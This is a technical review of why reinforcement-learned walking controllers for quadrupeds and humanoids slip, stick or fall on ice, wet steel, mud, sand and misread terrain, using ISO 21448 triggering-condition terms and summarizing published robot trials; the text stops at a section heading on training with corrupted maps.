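# Where learned legged robots slip and fall: terrain and surface changes as triggering conditions

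## Triggering conditions and how a learned walking controller is trained

A humanoid robot moves by pushing against the ground with two feet, and a quadruped with four. On many current machines, a neural network called a policy sets the next target angle for each joint. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots try movements, a scoring rule rates the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more frequent. The finished policy then runs on a real robot, on ground that the simulation only approximated. Ice, mud, an unseen drop or a sheet of glass can make that robot slip, stick or fall even when its motors, sensors and computers are all working.

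The usual reliability terms describe broken parts, so they are of little use for such falls. Car makers had the same problem with automated driving, where a working camera and working software can still mistake a road sign for a vehicle. ISO 21448, the standard that addresses this problem in cars, has terms that suit walking robots fairly well.

### Terms from the road-vehicle standard

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A robot has a functional insufficiency if, for example, it falls on ice because its policy was not trained on ice. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a burned-out motor controller that makes a robot fall.

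There are two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as a list of road signs that omits an uncommon one. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability; ISO's examples include short sensor range and limited actuation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

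An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. (ISO's full definition also includes reactions that leave foreseeable misuse unchecked.) In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the inaccurate perception. Triggering can also involve several conditions that build up gradually. If nobody has yet shown that a condition can set off the reaction, ISO calls it a potential triggering condition, a useful distinction for ground that merely looks dangerous.

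The standard does not define hazardous behaviour separately. The term appears in its definition of hazard, a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains someone or something that can be hurt and nobody controls the event in time. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a quadruped that topples on a staircase above a worker poses a much greater risk than one that topples in an empty tunnel, even though both behave the same way.

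ISO also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The table below numbers the areas as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) do in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, and its last column gives a walking-robot case for each.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | A walking-robot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Dry concrete that the robot crosses every day |
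| 2 | Yes | Yes | An icy ramp on which testers have seen it fall |
| 3 | No | Yes | A floor coating that turns slick when wet, which nobody has tried |
| 4 | No | No | An untried carpet that would give no trouble |

SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one, then change the design or restrict its use. They have to search for the unknown ones and argue from statistics that little risk remains. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A patch of ice at the top of a stairwell may pose more risk than a hundred kinds of gravel.

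All of this depends on stating the conditions the system is designed to work in, which ISO calls the operational design domain. For a walking robot these would include ground types, slope, step height, weather, speed and payload. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* makes the autonomous system itself responsible, by default, for staying inside the domain. That is hard for a legged robot, which may have no way of telling wet steel from dry before it steps. ISO treats switching on an automated function outside its domain as direct misuse, and reasonably foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. The analysis therefore still covers an operator who sends a robot onto ice that the manual rules out.

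### Carrying the terms over to robots that walk

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* covers only systems in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. Applying it to a legged robot is an analogy and does not certify the robot. A working draft of the next edition entered study on 3 July 2026.

An ISO committee draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, extends the method from road vehicles to machines such as excavators. The draft excludes machines that keep learning after the development phase. That exclusion would not apply to most learned walking controllers, because their developers freeze the network before deploying it.

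Nobody appears to have published a SOTIF analysis of a legged robot as of December 2026. The nearest work, *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), concerns emergency stops. It borrows from the car standards the idea of a minimal risk condition, a state that a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete its trip, such as being stopped at the roadside. For a Unitree G1 humanoid, Sun and colleagues chose a stable stance with both feet firmly on the ground. They then trained a second network to estimate the probability that the robot can reach this stance from its present state within a time limit, without falling or colliding. The study is restricted to a known task and environment, so it does not search for dangerous ground, and the chosen stance depends on a floor that holds.

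Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, treat the fall itself as a hazard, but within functional safety, the field of ISO 26262 and related industrial standards. They show that these standards fit walking machines badly because they are written for machines that become safe when the power is cut, whereas a walking biped without power falls over. An IEEE report (2025) on future standards for humanoids likewise found that most robot standards are written for fixed or statically stable machines. ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that balance actively, addresses part of this gap. In ProcessOnline's *Legged robots need more testing before real-world use*, the researcher Bowen Weng said there was no common agreement on how to test legged robots in the field.

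The closest precedent for treating the ground as a triggering condition is a study of a wheeled robot. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed SPIDER, a test robot that brakes when its lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) detects an obstacle. They took a dry, one-way road as the operational design domain, then added one adverse condition at a time. A formula gives the distance at which the brakes must come on. This is about 40 metres with their values of 50 km/h for speed, one second for response time, 2 m/s² for possible acceleration during that second and 5 m/s² for braking. Heavy rain reduces the braking that the tyres can deliver. If braking fell to 3 m/s², a figure chosen only for illustration, the robot would need about 46 metres even without accelerating first, and would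 hit the obstacle. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues identified rain-wet asphalt as a triggering condition by discussing how each scenario affects sensing, decision and actuation, so the finding rests on engineering judgement and not on a measured collision.

Wet asphalt is arguably a triggering condition even though the lidar data stay the same and the robot brakes exactly as it would on a dry road. The braking is inadequate on the wet surface, and ISO includes limited actuation among the performance insufficiencies. Wet asphalt more clearly counts for a legged robot, because a sliding foot shows up in the joint and inertial readings almost at once and changes what the controller does next.

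The analogy is weakest when applied to balance. ISO excluded established functions such as dynamic stability control from the standard on the grounds that engineers already have well-trusted methods for verifying them. For a walking robot, the function to verify is staying upright, and engineers have no such methods for it.

### Training a policy in simulation

Laboratories differ in the details, but most follow the same course. A physics simulator runs hundreds or thousands of copies of the robot side by side. Each copy receives a velocity command, consisting of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, which the simulator picks at random and changes every few seconds. At each control step, often 50 times a second, the policy receives the command, the joint angles and speeds, the tilt and rotation of the body, and its own previous output. It returns a target angle for each joint,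 twelve of them on a typical quadruped. A simple law then converts each target into a motor torque:

τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

Here q* is the joint's target angle, q and q̇ are its measured angle and speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The leg therefore acts like a damped spring. If the ground is lower than expected, or gives way, the leg meets little resistance and extends.

After every step the simulator computes a reward. A common form gives each copy up to one point for matching the commanded velocity and subtracts penalties:

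r = exp(−|v_command − v|² / σ) − Σ c_i p_i

The constant σ sets how strictly the robot must match the command. The penalties p_i, with weights c_i, discourage large torques, jerky motion, knocks to the knees and similar gait faults. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, J = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where γ is slightly below one so that later rewards count less.

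A training episode ends early when the robot falls, which most simulators detect as contact between the trunk and the ground or as excessive tilt. The simulated robot then restarts, losing any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. In many training schemes, this lost reward, sometimes with an added penalty, is the only way a fall affects training. The reward does not account for harm to people nearby, so a policy can score very well and still behave in ways that a safety engineer would consider too risky.

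An untrained policy falls at once on difficult terrain and learns little, so developers use a terrain curriculum. Simulated copies of the robot start on flat or gently uneven ground. Those that cross their patch move on to steeper slopes, rougher surfaces or higher steps, while those that fail go back to easier ones. The trained policy's abilities depend on which terrain types the developers built and what level of difficulty the copies reached.

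Simulated physics never exactly matches real physics. Sun and colleagues list friction, actuator dynamics, compliance and latency among the mismatches in this sim-to-real gap, and name domain randomization as a common remedy. For each copy of the robot, the simulator draws a new set of physical values, such as ground friction, payload mass, motor strength and sensor delay, and it may occasionally push the robot. If ξ is one such set and p(ξ) is the distribution it is drawn from, training now maximizes the average of J(ξ) over p(ξ). This matters for safety because training doesn't reward good behaviour outside the range of p(ξ), and even within that range the average can be high while the policy falls in rare conditions, such as when the robot carries a heavy payload on the slipperiest floor.

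A simulator can provide the exact friction and terrain height under every foot, which a real robot cannot measure. Privileged learning uses this information in two stages. Developers first train a teacher policy that receives the exact values. They then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's actions using only realistic sensor readings, usually including a stretch of recent history. The student has to infer friction and terrain from that history. A foot that slides produces a different sequence of joint speeds from one that grips, and the student's actions come to depend on the difference. But this difference appears only after the foot has touched down. Some developers skip the student stage and give the privileged information only to the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward.

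Finally, the developers copy the trained network onto the robot's computer and test it, often without any further learning. If the robot falls, they widen the randomization, add a terrain type or change the reward, and train again.

### Blind and perceptive controllers

A blind controller uses only proprioception, the sensing of the robot's own joints and body motion, so it detects a step in the terrain when a foot hits it. A perceptive controller also uses exteroception, the sensing of the surroundings, usually with a depth camera or lidar. Software combines these measurements into an elevation map, a grid around the robot that stores one ground height per cell. The policy receives heights sampled from this map.

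Perception lets a robot lift its foot before it reaches a step. A blind controller, which takes no camera input, avoids the errors that dust, glare and tall grass can cause in camera data. A policy trained on accurate terrain maps may place a foot where the map shows ground but there is none. Training with deliberately corrupted maps reduces this problem. Some designs also weigh the map against what the robot senses through its legs, as the gated belief encoder does in one controller for the quadruped ANYmal.

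Some walking controllers are model-based rather than learned. Model predictive control, for example, repeatedly optimizes a short forecast of the robot's motion, using explicit equations for its body and contacts. Hybrid controllers combine the two. For example, a neural network can choose the footholds while a model-based controller computes the forces. A fall by a model-based robot can show that a surface is difficult, but it is weak evidence about what a learned policy would have done there.

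### How ground departs from training

Ground can differ from what training assumed in its friction, its shape, its firmness, or in what the sensors report about it.

The friction coefficient μ is the largest ratio of sideways to normal force that a contact can carry before it slides. Ice, oil and algae lower μ below the training range, so the foot lands in the right place at the right time but then slides.

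A difference in terrain shape changes when and where the foot makes contact. If a step is higher than expected, the foot arrives early and stubs against the edge. Over an unexpected drop, the foot arrives late, so the leg extends into the gap and the body pitches after it. Terrain curricula mainly vary shape, so training covers it better than the other three differences, up to the height and steepness that the developers included.

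Training often leaves out variation in ground firmness. Simulators commonly treat the ground as rigid, so it supports the foot as soon as they touch. On deformable ground such as mud, sand or snow, the foot sinks first and support builds up later. The foot may also need a strong pull to come free, which a policy trained only on rigid ground has not practiced.

In the remaining kind of departure, the sensor readings don't match the ground. A laser beam can pass through glass or bounce off a polished floor, leaving a hole or no data in the map where the floor is solid. Snow and dense grass show up as a clean surface but will not bear weight. These errors don't affect a blind policy, but they may affect the navigation software that sends it velocity commands.

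An elevation map stores only one height per cell, so it describes the shape of the terrain but not how slippery or soft it is. Even a robot that uses such a map has to step on a surface to discover its friction and firmness. Real surfaces can also combine changes in shape, friction and firmness. Fresh snow on a staircase, for example, hides the edges, gives way underfoot and may cover ice.

### A wet steel plate

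Suppose a quadruped with a perceptive learned controller inspects a plant every night along the same route. The route crosses a steel cover plate that was dry on every earlier pass. One night a dripping pipe leaves a film of water on the plate.

The film is too thin to appear in the elevation map, so the robot approaches at its normal speed and begins its usual turn. Suppose also that the developers trained with μ between 0.4 and 1.0, and that μ on the wet plate is 0.2. A front foot lands, pushes sideways to turn the body, and slides. Within a few control steps, the joint and inertial readings differ from those of a planted foot, and the policy responds with a quicker, shorter step. This response worked in training at 0.4, but on the plate it still requires more sideways force than the contact can provide. The next foot also lands on wet steel and slides, the body rolls too far for the legs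 to push it back, and the trunk hits the plate.

The triggering condition is the water film on steel at a spot where the robot turns at speed. It activates more than one insufficiency. Two are gaps in specification, since the operational design domain allowed steel plates without specifying whether they could be wet, and the training range included no friction below 0.4. The robot also had no means of measuring friction ahead of its feet, which is a performance limitation. The hazardous behaviour is the fall, and harm depends on whether a technician was walking alongside. The route was familiar, but the combination of plate, water and turn was in area 3 (unknown and hazardous) until that night. It is now in area 2 (known and hazardous). A rubber mat, a lower speed limit or retraining on slipperier floors might move it to area 1, once testing confirms that the remedy works.

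If the plate had been shorter, the next foot would have landed on dry concrete and the robot would have kept walking. That would have been a slip without a fall. In a slip, a foot that should carry load moves along the surface. Slips are common on poor ground, and a policy trained with varied friction recovers from many of them. They matter because they can lead to a fall or be a warning of one. A fall occurs when the robot loses upright support and its trunk or another part of its body comes down on the ground, even if the robot can get up again.

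A robot can also fail without falling. It is stuck when it stays upright but makes no progress towards its commanded velocity, for example because a leg is caught in mud or its feet slide back at every step on a greasy ramp. Indoors this is mostly a nuisance, but in a mine or a burning building the robot may be lost, or someone may have to go into danger to retrieve it. An intervention is any case in which a human takes over, stops or physically helps the robot, including such a rescue. Test results depend heavily on which of these events the testers count. A success rate of 90 per cent can mean that the robot fell in ten of a hundred runs, or that it got stuck in ten without falling.

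## Mud, sand and loose gravel: controllers trained on rigid ground and on soft ground

Studies disagree on how well controllers trained on rigid ground work on soft ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a blind policy for the quadruped ANYmal on simulated rigid hills, steps and stairs. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation. But Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, states that controllers trained with rigid contact are ineffective on granular ground, such as sand and gravel. The experiments on each side differ in the robot's speed, its type of feet and how far the ground gives way, and these differences explain most of the disagreement.

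### Joint history in place of sight

ANYmal's controller samples the state of the body and joints every 20 milliseconds and gives the network the last 100 samples, or two seconds of history. The legs step at a basic rate of 1.25 cycles per second, so the history covers about two and a half strides. The network receives no input from foot contact sensors or a separate slip detector.

Lee and colleagues used privileged learning, training the student to copy both the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain. The network adjusts the timing and foot positions of a hand-designed trot, and a geometric calculation converts those positions into joint targets. The controller still counts as learned because all of its responses to terrain come from the network.

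The network's use of this history is clearest when a foot catches on the edge of a step. The leg's joints stop short of their targets, and on the next swing the foot rises higher, a reflex that nobody programmed. The left front foot rose at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, but as much as 22.5 cm after catching on a step. To find out what information the policy held about the terrain, Lee and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the terrain from the policy's internal values. After the collision, the reconstructed ground ahead of the front legs was higher and the estimate was less certain. Joint readings from the moment of collision still influenced the commanded foot height more than a second later.

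In simulation, Lee and colleagues also cut the history from two seconds to a single sample. The robot did about as well on even slopes, but it could not manage steps as high as before, and it failed most often when its hind legs reached them. A steady sideways push of 50 newtons also drove it further off course. The deviation was 35.5 per cent smaller with the full history.

Mud and snow disturb the joint readings in a similar way, because a leg extends further than expected or a foot is slow to lift. This is probably why the policy worked on both, although the field trials did not isolate the cause.

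Lee and colleagues compared the policy in a damp forest with an established model-based controller for ANYmal. The table gives walking speed and cost of transport, which is the mechanical power of the joint motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Surface | Speed, learned (m/s) | Speed, model-based (m/s) | Cost of transport, learned | Cost of transport, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
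| Moss | 0.452 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 | 0.197 | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Vegetation | 0.248 | no result | 1.23 | no result |

Under the learned controller, the robot walked a quarter slower in mud than on moss and used 64 per cent more energy per metre, but the mud did not cause a fall. The slower walking was not a failure to follow a command, because the controller receives a direction but no target speed.

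The model-based controller often failed on loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, and each time an operator reset it in a more stable position. Its speed and energy figures cover only the stretches it managed to walk, so they overstate its performance. The learned controller never failed in these trials, but the trials did not measure falls per kilometre, so they are weak evidence of how rare a fall in mud would be.

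Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, which walks without vision, would walk off a cliff if commanded to. They say its gait is conservative because it has to feel out the ground with its body.

### Outdoor success rates on a smaller robot

A year later, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), reported success rates for a blind learned controller on the Unitree A1, a relatively cheap quadruped weighing about 12 kg. They trained it on uneven but rigid terrain, with no stairs, no vegetation and nothing that sank or shifted.

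RMA uses two networks. Ten times a second, an adaptation network takes the last half second of joint states and actions and outputs eight numbers that summarize conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. The walking policy uses those numbers and runs 100 times a second. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the full system succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 52.1 per cent without the adaptation network.

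The outdoor trials used the real robot:

| Ground | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Sand, mud and dirt | 100% |
| Tall vegetation or a bush | 100% |
| Downhill over a mud pile | 100% |
| Across a cement pile and a pile of pebbles, on ground sloping steeply sideways | 80% |
| Down the stairs of a hiking trail | 70% |

Indoors, the robot also crossed a memory-foam mattress and a sheet of uneven foam in every trial. The manufacturer's model-based controller failed on the uneven foam.

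Kumar and colleagues attribute failures to large disturbances, such as a sudden drop on the way downstairs or rocks that obstruct several legs at once. Soft ground alone did not make the robot fail in these trials. The piles combined loose material with a steep side slope, and the trials did not test the two separately, so the combination may be the triggering condition there.

Each indoor set-up had only five trials. A robot with a 55 per cent chance of success in each trial would still pass all five about one time in twenty. The robot also moved slowly, because the reward for forward speed stopped rising at 0.35 m/s.

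### What soft ground does to a foot

On sand, a foot sinks until the grains underneath push back hard enough to carry the load. Meanwhile, the body drops and tilts towards that leg, and the spring-like joint control drives the foot deeper. Part of the next push-off then moves sand instead of the robot.

A foot also grips sand differently from hard ground, because sand behaves like a solid up to a certain load and flows beyond it. A foot that pushes backwards can therefore plough through the grains even when its sole is rough. One that sinks deeply has more material to push against, but it must rise further before it can swing forward. If the policy lifts it only as high as it would on a hard floor, the toe drags.

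Wet mud also resists the foot on the way up. Water and air take time to fill the space under a rising sole, so the pressure there drops and the foot sticks. The foot then leaves the ground late and swings low, and the leg may need more torque than its motors can deliver.

Loose stones give way more abruptly. A stone may hold at first touch, then roll or tip when the leg puts weight on it, after the robot has lifted other feet.

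A rigid simulator can imitate some of these effects. A foot that sinks 3 cm produces joint readings much like one that lands in a 3 cm hollow, and flowing sand resembles a slippery floor. Training on uneven ground with varied friction and random pushes therefore gives a policy some relevant practice, which would help explain the results of Lee and Kumar. But a rigid floor's resistance does not increase with the foot's depth or speed, and the floor does not hold the foot back as it lifts.

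### Adding grains to the simulator

Simulating every grain is far too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of simulated robots walking at once. A simple alternative is to simulate a floor that moves underfoot. In *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Lee trained a simulated quadruped with a 55 cm body on a grid of tiles that sink up to 5 cm under its feet. They found that the policy needed each foot's speed and recent history as inputs.

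The master's thesis *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* (2022), from the South Korean university KAIST, took a more physical approach. Choi, Ji and colleagues published the work in *Science Robotics* in 2023. They noted that existing learned policies did not work on soft ground, especially at high speed. They built a fast approximate model of granular ground, with settings that range from soft beach sand to hard asphalt, and a policy that identifies the ground as the robot runs. Their quadruped, Raibo, ran on beach sand at 3.03 m/s with its feet completely buried during each stance. The same policy ran on wet sand, soil, a soft air mattress and asphalt.

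The model rests on an observation about fast impacts. Grains under a descending foot jam together into a solid plug, which moves down with the foot and grows into a cone. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, set out the equations in a version extended for larger feet. With depth d measured downwards, the flat tip of the cone has area

A_flat = π (R − ν d / tan α)²

where R is the radius of the contact patch, α is the angle of the cone and ν is the rate at which it takes in grains. The tip shrinks as the foot sinks, and the sloping sides take over, with area

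A_cone = (πR² − A_flat) / cos α

The plug's mass, called the added mass because the foot has to move it, is

m_a = c_g φ ρ ν ∫ A_flat dz

Here φ is the fraction of the volume that the grains fill, ρ is their density, and c_g allows for surrounding grains that also move. The integral runs from the surface down to depth d. The total upward force on the foot is then

F = k ∫ A_flat dz + σ ∫ A_cone dz + c_d (dm_a/dt) v + m_a a

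where v and a are the foot's downward speed and acceleration, k and σ set how stiff the ground is, and c_d scales the drag.

The k and σ terms depend only on depth, so they apply even to a foot that sinks very slowly. The drag term comes from grains that join the plug and speed up to match it. The plug gains mass at a rate proportional to v, so drag grows with v², and doubling the foot's speed quadruples the drag at the same depth. The last term is the plug's inertia, which reduces the upward force while the foot is slowing down because the plug tends to keep moving.

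Sideways resistance has a separate formula:

F_side = k_D s d + b_D v_side

The ground's resistance to a sliding foot acts against the direction of sliding and increases with the foot's depth d, its sliding speed v_side and the distance s it has ploughed. Choi and colleagues measured s in a straight line from where the foot went in. Luo and colleagues measured it along the foot's path, which they found worked better. The ordinary friction limit also applies.

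A quadruped's foot is small enough for one cone to represent it. A humanoid often lands on the heel or edge of its sole, so one side of the sole sinks further than the other. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the soles into 154 elements about 2 cm across, each with its own cone, and constrain the elements of each foot to move as one rigid piece.

### Humanoids on sand, basalt and foam

The most direct test of rigid-ground training on real sand comes from Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*. They worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kg, and a different soil model, resistive force theory. This theory divides the sole into small patches and adds up the resistance on every patch below the surface:

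F = ∫ α |z| dS, with α = ρ g f(μ̃) G

The depth of a patch is z, and G depends on the directions in which the patch faces and moves. The function f(μ̃) = 894μ̃³ − 386μ̃² + 89μ̃ converts the internal friction of the grains, μ̃, into stiffness. Raising μ̃ from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the ground more than three times as stiff. For a flat sole pressing straight down, the force is proportional to depth, so a robot on one foot sinks about twice as deep as it does on two.

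Kamohara and colleagues trained one policy on rigid ground and others on this granular model. They then ran all of them in a separate, more detailed simulation using the material point method, which treats sand as a continuous material that can flow. An episode counted as a failure if the robot sank or tilted too far, or did not finish the course within ten seconds. They later tested the policies on a real beach volleyball court and a bed of loose basalt.

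| Test | Ground | Commanded speed | Policy trained on rigid ground | Policies trained on granular ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Basalt | 1.0–2.5 m/s | 98% success | 100% success |
| Simulated | Sand | 1.0–2.5 m/s | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated | Poppy seed | 1.0–2.5 m/s | 0% | 100% |
| Real robot | Dry sand | 0.5–1.0 m/s | Walked, following commands about as well as the others | Walked |
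| Real robot | Dry sand | 1.5 m/s | Walked, much less accurately | Walked |
| Real robot | Dry sand | 2.0–2.5 m/s | Failed | Ran |
| Real robot | Basalt | 0.5–2.5 m/s | Failed at every speed | Walked and ran |

On the volleyball court, the triggering condition was sand combined with a high commanded speed. The rigid-trained policy coped with sand at walking pace but failed when the commanded speed exceeded 1.5 m/s. Kamohara and colleagues explain that the grains exert only small forces on a slow foot. Listing sand as either safe or unsafe in a SOTIF analysis would leave out the effect of speed. An operational design domain could allow sand with a speed limit, if further trials confirmed where the limit lies.

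The results on basalt do not fit a simple rule based on speed. The policy trained on rigid ground succeeded in 98 per cent of simulated episodes on basalt, but could not keep its balance on the real basalt bed even at 0.5 m/s. The real basalt was rougher and less uniform than the volleyball sand, and Kamohara and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of slipping grains and uneven ground. A developer who relied on the simulated score would have classed basalt as a known safe scenario.

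The best policy trained on granular ground included an encoder, a network that estimates ground stiffness from recent joint readings. In simulation, the policy raised the swinging foot about 9 cm on stiff ground and up to 16 cm on the softest. On a real pile of loose sand, at 0.5 m/s, a comparison policy without the encoder dragged its foot through the sand and lost its balance. A change from firm to soft ground can thus be a triggering condition at a speed that causes no trouble on uniform sand.

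Luo and colleagues tested a two-legged robot, the EngineAI SA01, on rubber tiles, three grades of polyurethane foam, grass, sand and a rigid floor. With their learned policy, the robot walked forwards and backwards at 1.2 m/s for ten cycles on each surface without a failure. With policies trained using other contact models, including rigid ground, it did worse on the medium foam. It lifted its feet too little and either drove a joint to its limit or lost stability.

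Other controllers trained without soil coped better. Luo and colleagues also ran two published learned controllers, HT-2 and Clock, which they describe as relying on varied rigid terrain. Both have measured results on the real robot at every commanded speed from 0.3 to 1.2 m/s. HT-2 used 28 to 54 per cent more energy per metre than Luo's policy, and Clock used about 70 per cent more. Rigid-ground training can evidently produce a policy that keeps walking but wastes energy and strains the robot's joints, which affects battery life and wear.

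### Which soil model to train on

Both groups agree that biped simulators need a soil model, but each criticizes the kind the other uses. Luo and colleagues object that resistive force theory suits slow movements and leaves out the added mass that builds up under a fast foot. Kamohara and colleagues object that cone models give vertical forces a physical basis but use ordinary friction and springs for sideways forces.

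In simulation, policies trained on resistive force theory, on Luo's many-cone model and on a simpler two-dimensional theory all succeeded every time on flat and rough beds of poppy seed. On 30 cm of loose, weak sand, the success rates were 85 per cent for resistive force theory, 8 per cent for Luo's model and 3 per cent for the two-dimensional theory. Choi's single-cone model was left out of these tests because it produced too much sliding under a humanoid's large foot to train a policy reliably.

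The 85 per cent needs some discounting because the tests took place in a material point simulation. The function G in Kamohara's model was fitted to data from the same type of simulation, so the winning policy had trained on an approximation of the test. Luo and colleagues also found their own model best, in comparisons they designed. Neither set of results shows which model is closer to real sand. The choice of model hardly mattered on the easier beds, so a developer who expects only shallow, firm sand can probably use any of the three.

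### Walking pace and four feet

The successful rigid-trained robots were slow quadrupeds. ANYmal averaged less than half a metre per second on moss and mud, and the A1's training gave no reward for going faster than 0.35 m/s. A quadruped can often keep three feet, or at least a diagonal pair, on the ground while one foot sinks. Because these robots have small feet, it also matters less whether a foot lands flat or on an edge. The G1 also succeeded on dry sand at up to 1.0 m/s but failed at running speeds. Raibo, which ran at 3.03 m/s, had trained on simulated sand.

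On this evidence, rigid-ground training with varied friction and terrain is adequate for a slow quadruped on ground that yields by a few centimetres and then holds. The simulator should include soil if the robot will run, if it walks on two large feet, or if the ground changes from firm to soft along the route. This division is an inference across different robots. None of these experiments tested both Raibo and a fast quadruped trained only on rigid ground on the same beach, and none varied foot size alone. Vyas's statement about granular ground is too broad, since two quadrupeds and a humanoid, all trained on rigid ground, have walked on mud or sand.

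Moving slowly does not protect a robot if the ground stops supporting it completely. Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, using the Go2W, a quadruped with a wheel at the end of each leg. Their learned, blind policy drives the robot normally, keeps it balanced when a wheel loses support, and then backs it out to firm ground.

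In simulation, the robot drove at 0.1 to 0.5 m/s onto a floor that gave way within a fifth of a second of a wheel touching it. A policy trained on firm ground avoided falling in fewer than 20 per cent of trials at every speed, even when a separate system detected the collapse and commanded a retreat. The policy trained on collapses avoided falling in more than 90 per cent, although the forward command continued for one to three seconds after the collapse began. The limiting factor was therefore balance, since early warning did not help a policy that had not been trained to handle a loss of support.

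Kadokawa and colleagues were able to train for this with three simple rules instead of realistic soil. In one, the floor vanishes shortly after contact; in another, it sinks under load and then vanishes; in the last, it pushes the wheel sideways before it vanishes. They state that these are not physical models of ground failure. The variety of rules still mattered, because when they left one out of training, the success rate under that rule fell to about 40 per cent or lower, and to below 10 per cent when the missing rule was the abrupt one.

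The real robot was tested on a floor of blocks with a 40 cm gap. The gap was either covered with a thin sponge or a rubber sheet, or filled with wooden blocks or plastic balls. Each method had 25 trials with each material. The collapse-trained policy succeeded in more than four out of five trials on average with the sponge, the rubber and the balls, and did worst with the wooden blocks, which slid. The firm-ground policy with a learned detector almost never succeeded on the sponge or the rubber, and succeeded in about half of its trials or fewer on the wooden blocks and the balls.

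After collapse training, the policy sometimes retreated from sound ground. To a blind robot, rolling down a step produces readings much like those of a floor giving way. These mistaken retreats occurred in at most 10 per cent of simulated trials on any terrain, most often on descending steps, and none of the steps was higher than 8 cm. Kadokawa and colleagues advise adding terrain sensing where such steps are common. The policy had been trained on collapses only while moving forwards, and it succeeded in less than 20 per cent of simulated trials when it entered the collapsing area backwards.

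### Mud without a simulator

Mud remains the least understood of these surfaces. Sand has several usable models, but Kadokawa and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that no mud simulator is suitable for training controllers. The granular equations above include no force that holds down a rising foot, so training with them doesn't include pulling a stuck foot free.

The evidence on mud therefore comes from robots that were not trained on it. ANYmal and the A1 had no failures on mud, but neither study reports the mud's depth or a measure of its stickiness. An ANYmal later got stuck in a bog during a forest campaign, so the favourable results do not apply to all mud. A developer who needs to know what depth of mud a robot can handle has to test a real robot, with someone present to recover it if it gets stuck.

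## Snow, glass, reflective floors and drop-offs: when ANYmal's terrain map is wrong

ANYmal and the A1 crossed mud without seeing it, but they walked slowly. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave ANYmal's learned controller a terrain map as well as joint and inertial readings. The robot then reached 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice its speed with Lee's blind controller, and turned five times as fast.

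Outdoors, the map was often wrong. Snow, shiny metal and overhanging branches produced heights that did not match the ground, or no heights at all. Miki and colleagues report that the robot never fell in these deployments, but they admit that it might step off a cliff or a stepping stone. The robot copes with misread ground because its foot eventually lands on something and the landing corrects the error, which can't happen if it steps over a cliff edge.

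### What the map got wrong

ANYmal carried either two dome-shaped lidars or four depth cameras. Twenty times a second, software estimated the robot's position and added the latest distance measurements to an elevation map around it. The policy ran 50 times a second and received 52 map heights around each foot, on five rings that reached out to 48 cm. Where the map had no data, the software filled in a random height, so the policy got no explicit sign that the ground was unknown. It had to learn in training that randomly fluctuating heights carry no information.

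Miki and colleagues recorded these errors in the field:

| Ground or event | What the map contained |
|---|---|
| Reflective metal floor | A trench |
| Snow, seen by stereo cameras | No heights |
| Deep snow or soft vegetation | A firm surface at the top, although feet sink below it |
| Branches or a low ceiling | Tall obstacles standing on the ground |
| Ground behind an edge, especially uphill | No heights, because the edge blocks the view |
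| Slippery or yielding ground | Heights in the wrong place, because the position estimate had drifted |

These map errors have different causes. Stereo cameras measure depth by matching texture between two images, and snow has very little texture. Depth sensors calculate each point's position as if light travels in a straight line. A shiny floor can reflect the light onto another object, so the sensor records a point below the floor. Branches cause errors because a map with one height per cell cannot represent the free space under them.

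In SOTIF terms, these are potential triggering conditions that activate an insufficiency in the sensors or the map format. Whether the robot falls depends on how the policy uses the map. A policy that followed the map exactly would try to step over the false trench and would put its full weight on top of the snow.

### Training on corrupted maps

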